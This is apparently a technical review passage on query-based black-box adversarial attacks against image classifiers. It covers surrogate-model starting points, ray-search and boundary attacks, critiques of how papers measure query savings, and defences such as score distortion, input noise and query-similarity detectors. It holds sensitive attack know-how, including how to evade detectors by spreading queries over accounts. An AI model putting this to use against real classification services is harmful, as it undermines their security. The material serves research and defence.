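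An adversarial image made on a surrogate model can be a good starting point for a query attack even if it fails to transfer. Suppose the classifier under attack gives the target class t a probability of 0.0001 for the original image and 0.05 for the surrogate's image. It returns another label for both, but an attack that raises the probability of t has less far to go from 0.05. Such a head start is plausible because models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries. The surrogate's image is also already within the distance limit, so the attack doesn't have to move it closer to the original.

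### Hybrid attacks

Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, tested this under full-score feedback. (Suya also led the later survey of 164 attacks.) For each original image, their attack does the following:

1. Run projected gradient descent against several surrogates at once, towards t, to make a "local" adversarial example.
2. Query it. If the classifier returns t, stop.
3. Otherwise, start an ordinary query attack from it, with the limit still measured from the original image.

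For step 3 they used either NES or AutoZOOM, another attack that estimates gradients from random directions. The table shows targeted attacks on ordinary classifiers. They always targeted the class the classifier considered least likely, which should be the hardest target. The last column leaves out the images that transferred directly.

| Dataset, attack | Direct transfers | Success, original / local start | Queries per adversarial image, original / local start | Without direct transfers |
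|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AutoZOOM | 62.8% | 91.3% / 98.9% | 1,610 / 282 | 3,248 / 770 |
| MNIST, NES | 62.8% | 77.5% / 89.2% | 3,284 / 1,000 | 8,254 / 3,376 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM | 63.6% | 92.9% / 98.2% | 1,203 / 276 | 2,143 / 781 |
| CIFAR-10, NES | 63.6% | 98.8% / 99.8% | 1,091 / 340 | 1,632 / 934 |
| ImageNet, AutoZOOM | 3.4% | 95.4% / 98.0% | 44,354 / 30,089 | 45,166 / 31,174 |
| ImageNet, NES | 3.4% | 100% / 100% | 18,797 / 14,430 | 19,030 / 14,939 |

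The last column is the best evidence that failed transfers make useful starting points. Starting from them reduces the number of queries on CIFAR-10 by 64% with AutoZOOM and 43% with NES, and on ImageNet by 31% and 21%. Because so few images transfer on ImageNet, nearly all of the overall reduction there comes from the better starting point.

The ImageNet results are weaker than the paper's text suggests. Suya and colleagues put the overall saving at a third or more for every ordinary classifier, but their ImageNet figures work out at 32% and 23%. They give the limit per image as 10,000 queries, but the averages are too high for that, so the runs must have had a higher limit. The ImageNet test used only 100 images.

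### Classifiers that need a different surrogate

Starting points from local models hardly helped against adversarially trained classifiers, which are trained on adversarial examples to resist them. Suya and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on two such classifiers, and the local starting points reduced the number of queries by less than 4% in three of the four tests. With AutoZOOM on CIFAR-10, the original image was a better starting point than the local one for 269 of 1,000 images.

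The problem seems to be that the surrogates and the target classifier were trained differently. Switching to adversarially trained surrogates raised the CIFAR-10 savings from 3.8% to 20.5% with AutoZOOM and from 0.7% to 32.1% with NES. But against an ordinary classifier, the switch reduced AutoZOOM's savings from 77.1% to 35.7%. Combining all five surrogates didn't solve this, because the combined attack still transferred poorly to the adversarially trained classifier. An attacker who doesn't know how the provider trained its classifier would have to try both kinds of surrogate on a few images.

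Suya and colleagues also tried to improve the surrogates during the attack by retraining them on the queried images and the labels returned. This cut AutoZOOM's average on MNIST from 282 queries to 194, but on CIFAR-10 it raised the average from 276 to 459 and lowered the transfer rate from 65.6% to 19.7%. The researchers suspect that the queried images were too similar to be good training data. They didn't try retraining on ImageNet because of the computation required.

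### Attacking the easiest images first

An attacker who wants some adversarial images, but doesn't care which, can save far more by choosing where to spend queries. Suya and colleagues first query every local adversarial example once, beginning with those that fooled the most surrogates in the fewest steps. They then rank the remaining images by the loss

max(0, log p* − log p_t),

where p_t is the classifier's probability for t and p* is its highest probability for any other class. The scores come from the query already spent on checking for transfer, so the ranking is free. The next table gives the total queries for AutoZOOM on 100 ImageNet images, all with local starts.

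| Adversarial images wanted | Ranked | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 15,046 |
| 2 | 39 | 45,136 |
| 5 | 18,351 | 135,406 |
| 10 | 78,844 | 285,855 |

Most of the drop from 15,046 to 28 queries comes from checking every image before starting any long attack, rather than from the ranking. About three of the 100 images transfer directly, so checking the 100 images in random order would find one after roughly 25 queries. Ranking by loss does seem to help afterwards, since the images found after the direct transfers took about 11,000 to 12,000 queries each, compared with an average of 31,174.

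The random-order figures look calculated rather than measured, since they equal the average number of queries per image times 0.5, 1.5, 4.5 and 9.5. An attacker working in random order would need about 30,000 queries on average for the first success, twice the reported figure.

### Search directions from surrogates

A surrogate can also guide an attack after it has started. Tashiro, Song and Ermon, in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, noticed that random pixel noise barely changes a classifier's scores. Their method, Output Diversified Sampling (ODS), draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class and finds the direction in which the weighted sum of the scores rises fastest:

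v = ∇(w · f(x)) / ‖∇(w · f(x))‖,

where w is the list of weights and f(x) the list of raw scores. With three classes and weights of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5, a small step along v raises 0.8f₁ − 0.3f₂ + 0.5f₃. New weights give a new direction. If the attacker computes v on a surrogate, steps along it also tend to produce varied scores on the classifier under attack.

The paper uses ODS for starting points only in white-box attacks, where each restart takes two ODS steps from the original image to reach a different starting point. In black-box attacks, ODS supplies search directions. For example, the targeted Boundary Attack still starts from a target-class image but draws its random noise from ODS. The table shows median l2 distances for 300 ImageNet images on ResNet-50.

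| Targeted attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 73.9 | 41.9 | 27.1 |
| HSJA | 65.9 | 34.0 | 18.3 |
| Boundary Attack with ODS | 27.2 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Boundary Attack with ODS, surrogates trained on other classes | 41.7 | 13.7 | 8.4 |

This large gain comes entirely from refinement. In Reza and colleagues' tests on the same type of classifier, CGBA-H needed 20,000 queries to reach 4.0. The four surrogates used for the third row included a ResNet-34, which is closely related to the classifier under attack and probably helped.

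The last row is more surprising because Tashiro and colleagues trained those surrogates on 100 ImageNet classes that did not overlap with the test classes, and the attack still beat HSJA easily. A surrogate can evidently provide useful directions even when it was not trained on the target class and so has no score for t to increase.

### Label-only attacks that start from a surrogate

Park, Miller and McLaughlin's 2024 attack, SQBA (*Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*), uses a surrogate model both to find a starting point and to choose search directions. It builds a first adversarial image from the sign of the surrogate's gradient and moves it towards the original by binary search. It then computes several surrogate gradients at points between the two images and follows the one that brings it closest to the original. When progress stalls, it switches to HSJA's method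 of estimating the gradient from random directions.

All the tests are untargeted. On ImageNet with VGG-16, and a perturbation of at most 10% of the image's l2 norm, SQBA with a ResNet-18 surrogate succeeded on 65.5% of images within 100 queries and 80.9% within 1,000, compared with 2.2% and 40.8% for HSJA. SQBA gains its lead in the first 100 queries, but Park and colleagues don't show how much of it comes from the first image and how much from the gradients that follow. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two attacks were nearly equal after 1,000 queries, at 22.5% for SQBA and 22.1% for HSJA.

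*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. Its attacks extend Sign-OPT, which makes a small random change to its current direction from the original image and uses one query to learn whether the boundary became nearer or farther. Prior-Sign-OPT adds a surrogate's gradient to the directions it tests. Prior-OPT also uses binary search to measure how much the distance to the boundary changes along that gradient and along the combined random directions, then weights the two in proportion to those changes. If a small step along the surrogate's gradient shortens the distance by 0.03 and an equal step along the random combination shortens it by 0.01, the surrogate's gradient gets three times the weight.

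The surrogate's gradient doesn't have to be very accurate to help. Suya and colleagues found that their surrogates' gradients were almost at right angles to those of the attacked classifiers, and stopped using them for directions. But by Ma and colleagues' formula, adding one surrogate gradient makes Prior-OPT's estimate better than Sign-OPT's once that gradient's cosine with the true gradient exceeds about √(2/πd), where d is the number of pixel values. For a 224 by 224 photograph, that threshold is 0.002. With 200 directions in total, Sign-OPT's estimate has an expected cosine of about 0.03, and including a surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.1 would raise that to roughly 0.10. The formula doesn't count the extra binary searches, which take tens of queries each.

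In untargeted attacks, Ma and colleagues started the same methods either from a random direction or from an adversarial image made on the surrogate. The table shows mean l2 distances on Inception-v4, with Inception-ResNet as the surrogate.

| Attack | Starting direction | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-Sign-OPT | Random | 82.0 | 42.4 | 12.8 | 5.8 |
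| Prior-Sign-OPT | From surrogate | 23.6 | 15.3 | 8.1 | 4.9 |
| Prior-OPT | Random | 49.3 | 18.1 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Prior-OPT | From surrogate | 22.9 | 12.2 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

The surrogate start more than halves the distance at 1,000 queries. With Prior-OPT, this advantage disappears by 4,000 queries, and the random start ends with the smaller distance. On the other four classifiers in this comparison, the surrogate start still gave a smaller distance at 10,000 queries, but by less than 0.5. Better refinement makes the start matter less, and its effect lasts longer than the start's. Plain Sign-OPT, starting from random directions, still had a distance of 8.8 after 10,000 queries.

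In targeted attacks, Ma and colleagues start every method from the same target-class image, so any difference between the methods again comes from refinement. The next table gives mean l2 distances after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries on two transformer classifiers, with two surrogates.

| Targeted attack | ViT | GC ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 55.9 / 23.8 / 8.3 | 53.0 / 28.2 / 13.2 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 53.9 / 20.7 / 7.5 | 51.5 / 25.1 / 11.4 |
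| Prior-OPT | 53.4 / 24.7 / 12.7 | 47.7 / 23.2 / 12.7 |

These gains are modest, and on ViT, Prior-OPT ends well behind the method it was meant to improve. The gains are larger on Inception-v4, where Prior-Sign-OPT with two surrogates reaches 19.3 after 8,000 queries, compared with 32.1 for Sign-OPT. Ma and colleagues think Prior-OPT's binary searches use queries poorly when the surrogate's gradient is inaccurate.

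One cause of inaccuracy is specific to targeted attacks. A direction that leads to class t on the attacked classifier may never reach t on the surrogate. The attack then uses whichever wrong class the surrogate returns near that distance, so its gradient points towards that class instead of t. Random directions guard against this. Without them, an attack on GC ViT using only the two surrogates' gradients was ahead of Sign-OPT at first, at 41.5 after 1,000 queries, then stalled at 37.8.

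### When the surrogate has no such class

Making a starting point locally normally requires a surrogate that has the target class among its labels. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have ...*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues removed this requirement. They grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, such as "snake" and "lizard", and trained the surrogates and the attacked classifiers on separate sets of 15.

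To target a class the surrogate lacks, the attacker picks one of the surrogate's own classes as a stand-in. To find it, the attacker sends ordinary images of the surrogate's classes to the attacked classifier and records the labels. If the classifier often labels lizard images "snake", then "lizard" can stand in for "snake". This takes some queries, but they are made only once and the results serve all later attacks. The researchers compared making the image by raising the surrogate's score for the stand-in class with making it by bringing the surrogate's internal features closer to those of that class.

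| Target class | Stand-in class | Reached the target, score method | Reached the target, feature method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Spider | Insect | 7.0% | 44.4% |
| Weasel family | Monkey | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| Beetle | Spider | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% |

These are averages over six classifiers, with an l-infinity limit of 16/255, or about 0.063. All the pairs were among those the classifiers confused most, yet the results range from 2% to 65%, so a strong resemblance between two classes does not guarantee a high rate. The choice of method matters just as much. The score method is closer to what Suya and colleagues used. Inkawhich and colleagues report best targeted transfer rates of about 50% between ImageNet models with identical classes, so the 3.4% in the hybrid attacks probably understates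 what a newer white-box attack would achieve.

They also used the transferred images to start a query attack with full scores. For the weasel family, with "monkey" as the stand-in, the success rates were as follows.

| Start | 0 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 12% | 30% |
| Score method | 9% | 31% | 55% |
| Feature method | 24% | 61% | 81% |

Of the 76% of images on which the feature method's direct transfer failed, the query attack succeeded on three-quarters within 1,000 queries, compared with 30% of images when it started from the originals. Direct transfers therefore don't explain the gap, and a start can help even if it comes from a surrogate without the target class and doesn't yet fool the classifier. The evidence covers four pairs, all with fair transfer rates, and the result may not hold for a pair like "large vehicle" and "boat".

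### Against a target-class image

A target-class image is much easier to obtain than a good surrogate. A local start requires models for a similar task with known parameters, preferably with the right classes and the right kind of training. It spares the attacker from finding a picture of t, which could matter if t is a rare class, but a surrogate that covers a rare class is probably harder to find than a photograph of it.

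The local start is much closer to the original. Under the limit of 0.05, it is at most 19.4 away in l2 distance for a 224 by 224 photograph, whereas the first boundary point on the way from a random target-class image is about 85 away. But the local start is usually outside class t. If the attacker sees full scores, the attack can still raise the score of t from there. If the attacker sees only a single label, such a start gives no more information than the original, which is why the targeted label-only attacks of Tashiro and colleagues and Ma and colleagues begin with target-class images and use surrogates only for directions.

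Top-k feedback lies in between. If the local start puts t in the top k, the attacker can read t's score from an image already within the distance limit and doesn't need to shrink the box slowly. Suya and colleagues expected their starts to help with limited feedback but tested only full scores. None of these papers runs the same targeted attack from both kinds of start. An attacker who has both can use one query to check the local start, then switch to the target-class image if t is not in the top k.

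## How the query savings are measured and whether defences remove them

Copy and Paste succeeded after a median of 1,028 queries, GuidedRay after a median of 645 on ImageNet, and TEA after an average of 251. These figures are not comparable, because each paper defines success differently.

### What counts as success

The table converts each definition into a typical change per pixel value, which is the l2 distance divided by the square root of the number of values.

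| Attack | Success means | Typical change per pixel value at that point | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 attack of Ilyas and colleagues | l-infinity distance of 0.05 | At most 0.05 | 49,624 (median) |
| Copy and Paste | l2 distance of 25.89 | 0.05 | 1,028 (median) |
| GuidedRay, ImageNet | l-infinity distance of 0.2 | At most 0.2 | 645 (median of successes) |
| TEA | 60% of the distance removed | About 0.14 | 251 (mean) |

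Changing every value in an image by 0.05 reaches both the l-infinity and l2 limits. The l2 limit is looser, because an image with a conspicuous patch can meet it while exceeding the l-infinity limit.

GuidedRay's limit of 0.2 is looser still. Ray Search moves every value by the same amount, so a finished 224 by 224 image can be almost 78 from the original in l2 distance. HSJA and CGBA are at about 85 after only their first binary search. The final distance that TEA's percentage allows also depends on the pair of photographs. A 60% reduction counts as the same success whether it takes the distance from 150 to 60 or from 80 to 32.

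### Medians that leave out failures

Yuan and colleagues compute their medians only over successful trials, which can make a weaker attack look faster, as in their ImageNet results for two of GuidedRay's rivals.

| Attack | Success at 500 queries | At 1,000 | At 3,000 | At 5,000 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | 15.0% | 18.3% | 25.5% | 35.5% | 994 |
| Bounce | 12.8% | 15.6% | 22.7% | 29.0% | 750 |

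HSJA has more successes at every query count, but its median is higher because it also solves harder images late in the run. Similarly, GuidedRay and RayS both have medians of about 1,300 on CIFAR-10, although GuidedRay succeeds twice as often. Yuan and colleagues therefore report success rates beside the medians. For GuidedRay and its fastest rival on each dataset, they also report the number of queries needed for 20% or 30% of all trials to succeed, which is a better basis for comparison.

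Diehl and colleagues seem to calculate their medians over all images, since 49% of their tuned attacks had succeeded by 1,000 queries and the median is 1,028.

### What the attacker gets for free

Diehl and colleagues count the queries that test their composites, and Yuan and colleagues count every test of a direction. Neither counts the effort of finding target-class images. This omission matters little for a single image, which takes one query to check. The number of images and access to a surrogate model matter much more.

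Unequal resources can reverse the ranking of two attacks, as Suya and colleagues showed. Tashiro and colleagues had reported that an attack guided by four surrogates needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack, which used none. When Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack starting images made on the same four surrogates, its average fell to 117, which eliminated the guided attack's published advantage. That average reflects both direct transfer and better starting points, because some of the images fooled the classifier at once.

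### Baselines that did not work

A new attack also looks better if the older attacks in the comparison perform poorly. HSJA is a useful check because several groups have measured its targeted version on ResNet-50. The table gives its median l2 distance.

| Where the test appears | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA paper | 72.0 | 38.8 | not given | 11.0 |
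| CGBA paper | 64.3 | 34.6 | not given | 8.0 |
| ODS paper | 65.9 | 34.0 | 18.3 | not given |
| TEA paper | 86.8 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 79.6 |

Three groups' results agree closely, but in the fourth test HSJA makes almost no progress. On VGG16, Swaminathan and Akgün report a median of exactly 85.219 at every count from 5,000 to 20,000 queries. Even slow progress would change the last decimal place, so many runs had probably stopped altogether. Rounding could be the cause, because HSJA compares images whose pixel values differ by about a millionth, and software that stores them with too little precision makes them identical.

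TEA's claim of 70% fewer queries comes from a comparison with AHA, so it does not depend on HSJA. But the charts and tables that include HSJA exaggerate TEA's lead over older methods.

HSJA seems to have worked properly in the GuidedRay tests. Chen and colleagues, who introduced HSJA, also measured l-infinity distances, which roughly predict the success rates Yuan and colleagues found.

| Dataset | HSJA paper: median l-infinity distance at 5,000 queries | GuidedRay paper: limit | GuidedRay paper: HSJA's success at 5,000 queries |
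|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.028 | 0.03 | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.124 | 0.03 | 16.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.219 | 0.2 | 35.5% |

If the median is just under the limit, the success rate should be just over half, as it is on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet rate is a little lower than expected, but the two tests used different classifiers.

### Which images are in the sample

Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much results depend on the choice of source images. They drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images each from 19,025 ImageNet images that seven classifiers all labelled correctly. Between samples, the share of adversarial images that transferred from one classifier to another differed by up to 12.5 percentage points, the average l2 distance by up to 1.01, and the average l-infinity distance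 by up to 0.03.

The 12.5 points are the difference between the highest and lowest of 10,000 draws. For a success rate near 50%, chance alone would spread that many draws over about 12 points, so the usual margin of error for 1,000 images, about three points either way, still seems right. Several of the tests of starting points used 100 images, for which the margin is about ten points.

This noise largely cancels when a paper runs every attack on the same images, but not when a reader compares figures from two papers. The samples may also differ systematically. Ozbulak and colleagues found that about half of their images changed label on at least one classifier when ordinary noise was added or the contrast was changed. Images whose second-highest class probability was close to the highest also needed smaller perturbations. A paper that uses many such images will report better results for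 any attack. Chen and colleagues drew their 100 ImageNet originals from only ten classes, which makes an unusual sample more likely.

Ozbulak and colleagues studied transfer between models and counted any wrong label as a success. Targeted query attacks have two more sources of variation, the target class and the starting image, and nobody seems to have measured all three together.

### When the target object is still visible

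Diehl and colleagues question whether composites like the wombat with a visible patch of snake should count as successes. They argue that a picture showing both a car and a dog should not count as adversarial, since "dog" is a reasonable label for it.

One reply is that refinement can remove the patch. Diehl and colleagues show examples in which fewer than 1,000 further queries made the change almost invisible. In one, the finished image was at a distance of only 1.47 from the original. Even if that whole difference lay in a patch covering 4% of the picture, a typical pixel value there would have changed by 0.014, or less than four of the 256 brightness levels.

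This is a good defence of the method, but not of the query counts. The attacks needed a median of 1,028 queries to reach a distance of 25.89, where the same patch could still differ from the original by 0.25 at a typical value. Some attacks counted as successes may therefore have left a visible animal in the picture.

A fairer test would show people the images and count how many queries an attack needs before they no longer notice the target object. The same rule should apply to attacks that start from a whole photograph, which can leave a faint trace of that photograph. An easier option is to require a small l-infinity distance as well as a small l2 distance, though this would favour attacks designed for l-infinity. The composite might well keep its advantage under a stricter rule. In the example with the water bottle and the lion, the composite was four times closer to the original after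 10,000 queries, but that is one pair of images.

Diehl and colleagues also suggest testing against classifiers that detect several objects, or at least judging the top k labels instead of only the first. A system that answered "car, dog" for the composite would be right, so an attack would have to produce the label "dog" without a visible dog. The attack on Google's service did this with a picture of skiers that kept the label "dog".

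### Adversarially trained classifiers

Suya and colleagues recommend testing attacks in harder settings, because success rates near 100% on ordinary classifiers make it hard to tell which attack is better. Yuan and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with two defended versions of ResNet-50. One was trained with ordinary adversarial training and the other with TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on normal images against stability under small changes. The table gives success rates at 5,000 queries, with an l-infinity limit of 0.03.

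| Attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidedRay | 81.0% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Bounce | 69.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| HSJA | 51.8% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Tangent Attack | 51.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Sign-OPT | 8.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

GuidedRay is still the best attack, with 57 successes in 1,000 trials compared with at most 13 for any other. A better start evidently helps on a few images, but the defence removes about 93% of GuidedRay's successes.

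More queries hardly help the older attacks against defended classifiers. Against adversarial training, HSJA's success rate rises only from 0.9% at 500 queries to 1.2% at 5,000, while on the undefended classifier it rises from 3.5% to 51.8%. This is probably because, for most originals, the defended classifier assigns the target class to no images within 0.03 of the original, or almost none, which no choice of starting image could change. Yuan and colleagues do not report a white-box attack on the same classifiers, which would show how many originals can be attacked at all and so whether 5.7% is near the maximum. They also did not test defended classifiers on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, or with more than one target-class image.

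### Misleading scores

A service can also alter the scores it returns so that an attacker cannot tell whether a change helped. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) does this by changing the margin, which is the score of the top class minus the next highest score. It divides the possible margins into intervals and distorts the values within each, so that a smaller true margin often looks larger. With the published settings, a true margin of 5 appears as 0.3 and a true margin of 4 appears as 0.6. An untargeted attack that reduces the true margin from 5 to 4 therefore discards a useful change, because the reported margin has risen.

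Fu and colleagues tested the defence against untargeted Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, with 2,500 queries per image. The attack reduced one classifier's accuracy to 1.6% without the defence and to 72.3% with it. They also designed attack variants to get around the defence, and the most successful of these reduced accuracy to 60.9%.

The defence never changes the label, so Fu and colleagues say that it "neither helps nor harms" against label-only attacks. HSJA, CGBA, TEA and GuidedRay would therefore work as before. The alternating attack of Ilyas and colleagues would be affected, because it uses the score of t while t is the top class, and the defence alters that score. An attacker could respond by ignoring the scores. This takes more queries than an attack with reliable full scores, but it may add few under top-k feedback, where SignFlip already does better than the attacks that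 use the top score.

Other recent defences also address attacks that read scores, among them *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*.

### Noise near the decision boundary

Label-only attacks are more vulnerable to a defence that adds random noise to each incoming image before classifying it, because the same image near the decision boundary then gets different labels on different queries. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, this defence raised accuracy under the standard Square Attack from 1.6% to 46.4% and 53.3% at two noise levels. It also made the classifier mislabel 2.6% and 4.2% of the unaltered images, all of which it had classified correctly without noise.

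The experiments did not include label-only attacks, but a rough calculation suggests how much the noise would impair HSJA. If the service's noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 at each pixel value, it typically moves the image by 0.01 towards or away from a flat boundary. HSJA's samples move it by about 0.000001, which is 10,000 times less. The noise therefore determines nearly every label, and HSJA's estimate of the boundary's normal becomes almost random. HSJA could sample much farther from the boundary point, but the estimate would then be less accurate wherever the boundary curves.

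Binary search has a related problem because one wrong label sends it into the wrong half of the interval, and later queries cannot correct the mistake. The resulting error is small compared with the distance to the original image, but HSJA needs a far more precise boundary point.

Noise of this size should affect the choice of a starting image much less than it affects the later refinement. CGBA's search looks for boundary points that are tens of units closer to the original, so the noise would rarely change which image is chosen. A good start might therefore help more against a noisy service than against an ordinary one, because it replaces part of the refinement that the noise disrupts, but this is untested.

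The finished image also has to tolerate noise, because an image exactly on the boundary would lose its label in about half of all noisy queries. Diehl and colleagues suggest modifying boundary attacks to keep some distance from the boundary, which they consider necessary for such attacks to work in the real world. If the boundary is flat, this adds very little perturbation. An image 0.016 inside the target class would keep its label 95% of the time under the same noise. If the target region is narrow or strongly curved, a point where the image keeps its label this reliably may be much farther from the original or may not exist.

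### Detecting similar queries

Repeating each query and taking the majority answer would reduce the noise but make the attack easier to detect. Chen and colleagues, who proposed storing each user's recent queries, say an attack's queries resemble one another because each step moves the image only slightly and because estimating a direction takes many samples around the same point. Both reasons apply wherever the attack starts. One of their examples is the label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues, which begins with an image from another class.

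*Blacklight* (2020) describes a detector that looks for matching pieces of images rather than whole images. It checks each query against those of all users, so opening a new account does not help the attacker. But ordinary customers also send similar images, such as successive frames from a security camera.

The detector of Lee and colleagues is meant to distinguish attack queries from camera frames. Once it has a group of at least 15 similar queries, it checks whether the score of the class returned for the first query follows a pattern over time. An attack bases each query on earlier answers, so its scores tend to be correlated, while those of camera frames should not be. The service computes the scores itself, so the check works even if the attacker sees only labels.

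The next table gives averages over five attacks on ImageNet.

| Detector | Attack queries detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 6% |

The new detector identified attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Almost all the savings from a better starting image come after that point. But if one query in 10,000 belonged to an attack, a false positive rate of 6% would flag about 600 legitimate queries for every malicious one.

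Query savings still matter when a service detects attacks. Suppose a service closes an account after 45 queries and does not connect it with the attacker's other accounts. At the median query counts reported by Diehl and colleagues, an attack from the closest whole photograph would need about 122 accounts, while the tuned attack from a composite would need 23. Fu and colleagues note that detection pushes attackers to use fewer queries, even if the attack takes longer. Starting images that succeed within a handful of queries, such as the wombat composite, give a detector very few queries to analyse.

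Attackers can also try to make their queries look less alike. Lee and colleagues tested such attacks on 20 images per dataset. Within 50,000 queries on ImageNet, the adapted Boundary Attack succeeded against Blacklight on 55% of images and the adapted HSJA on 35%. Neither succeeded against the first stage of the new detector. Twenty images are too few for precise rates, and later evasion methods may do better.

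Neither of these 2026 defence papers reports testing a targeted attack that starts from a target-class image. Fu and colleagues limit their study to untargeted attacks. Lee and colleagues define success as any wrong label and mention no target classes. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), another defence based on query history, would be a natural candidate for such a test.

The results of Lee and colleagues probably carry over to the refinement stage of a targeted attack, because HSJA sends the same kind of closely spaced samples with or without a target. It is harder to predict whether a defence would detect the opening queries. A targeted HSJA attack begins with about 26 blends of two photographs, and these blends differ widely at first and then become nearly identical. Composites may be easier to detect, because every candidate contains most of the same original image.
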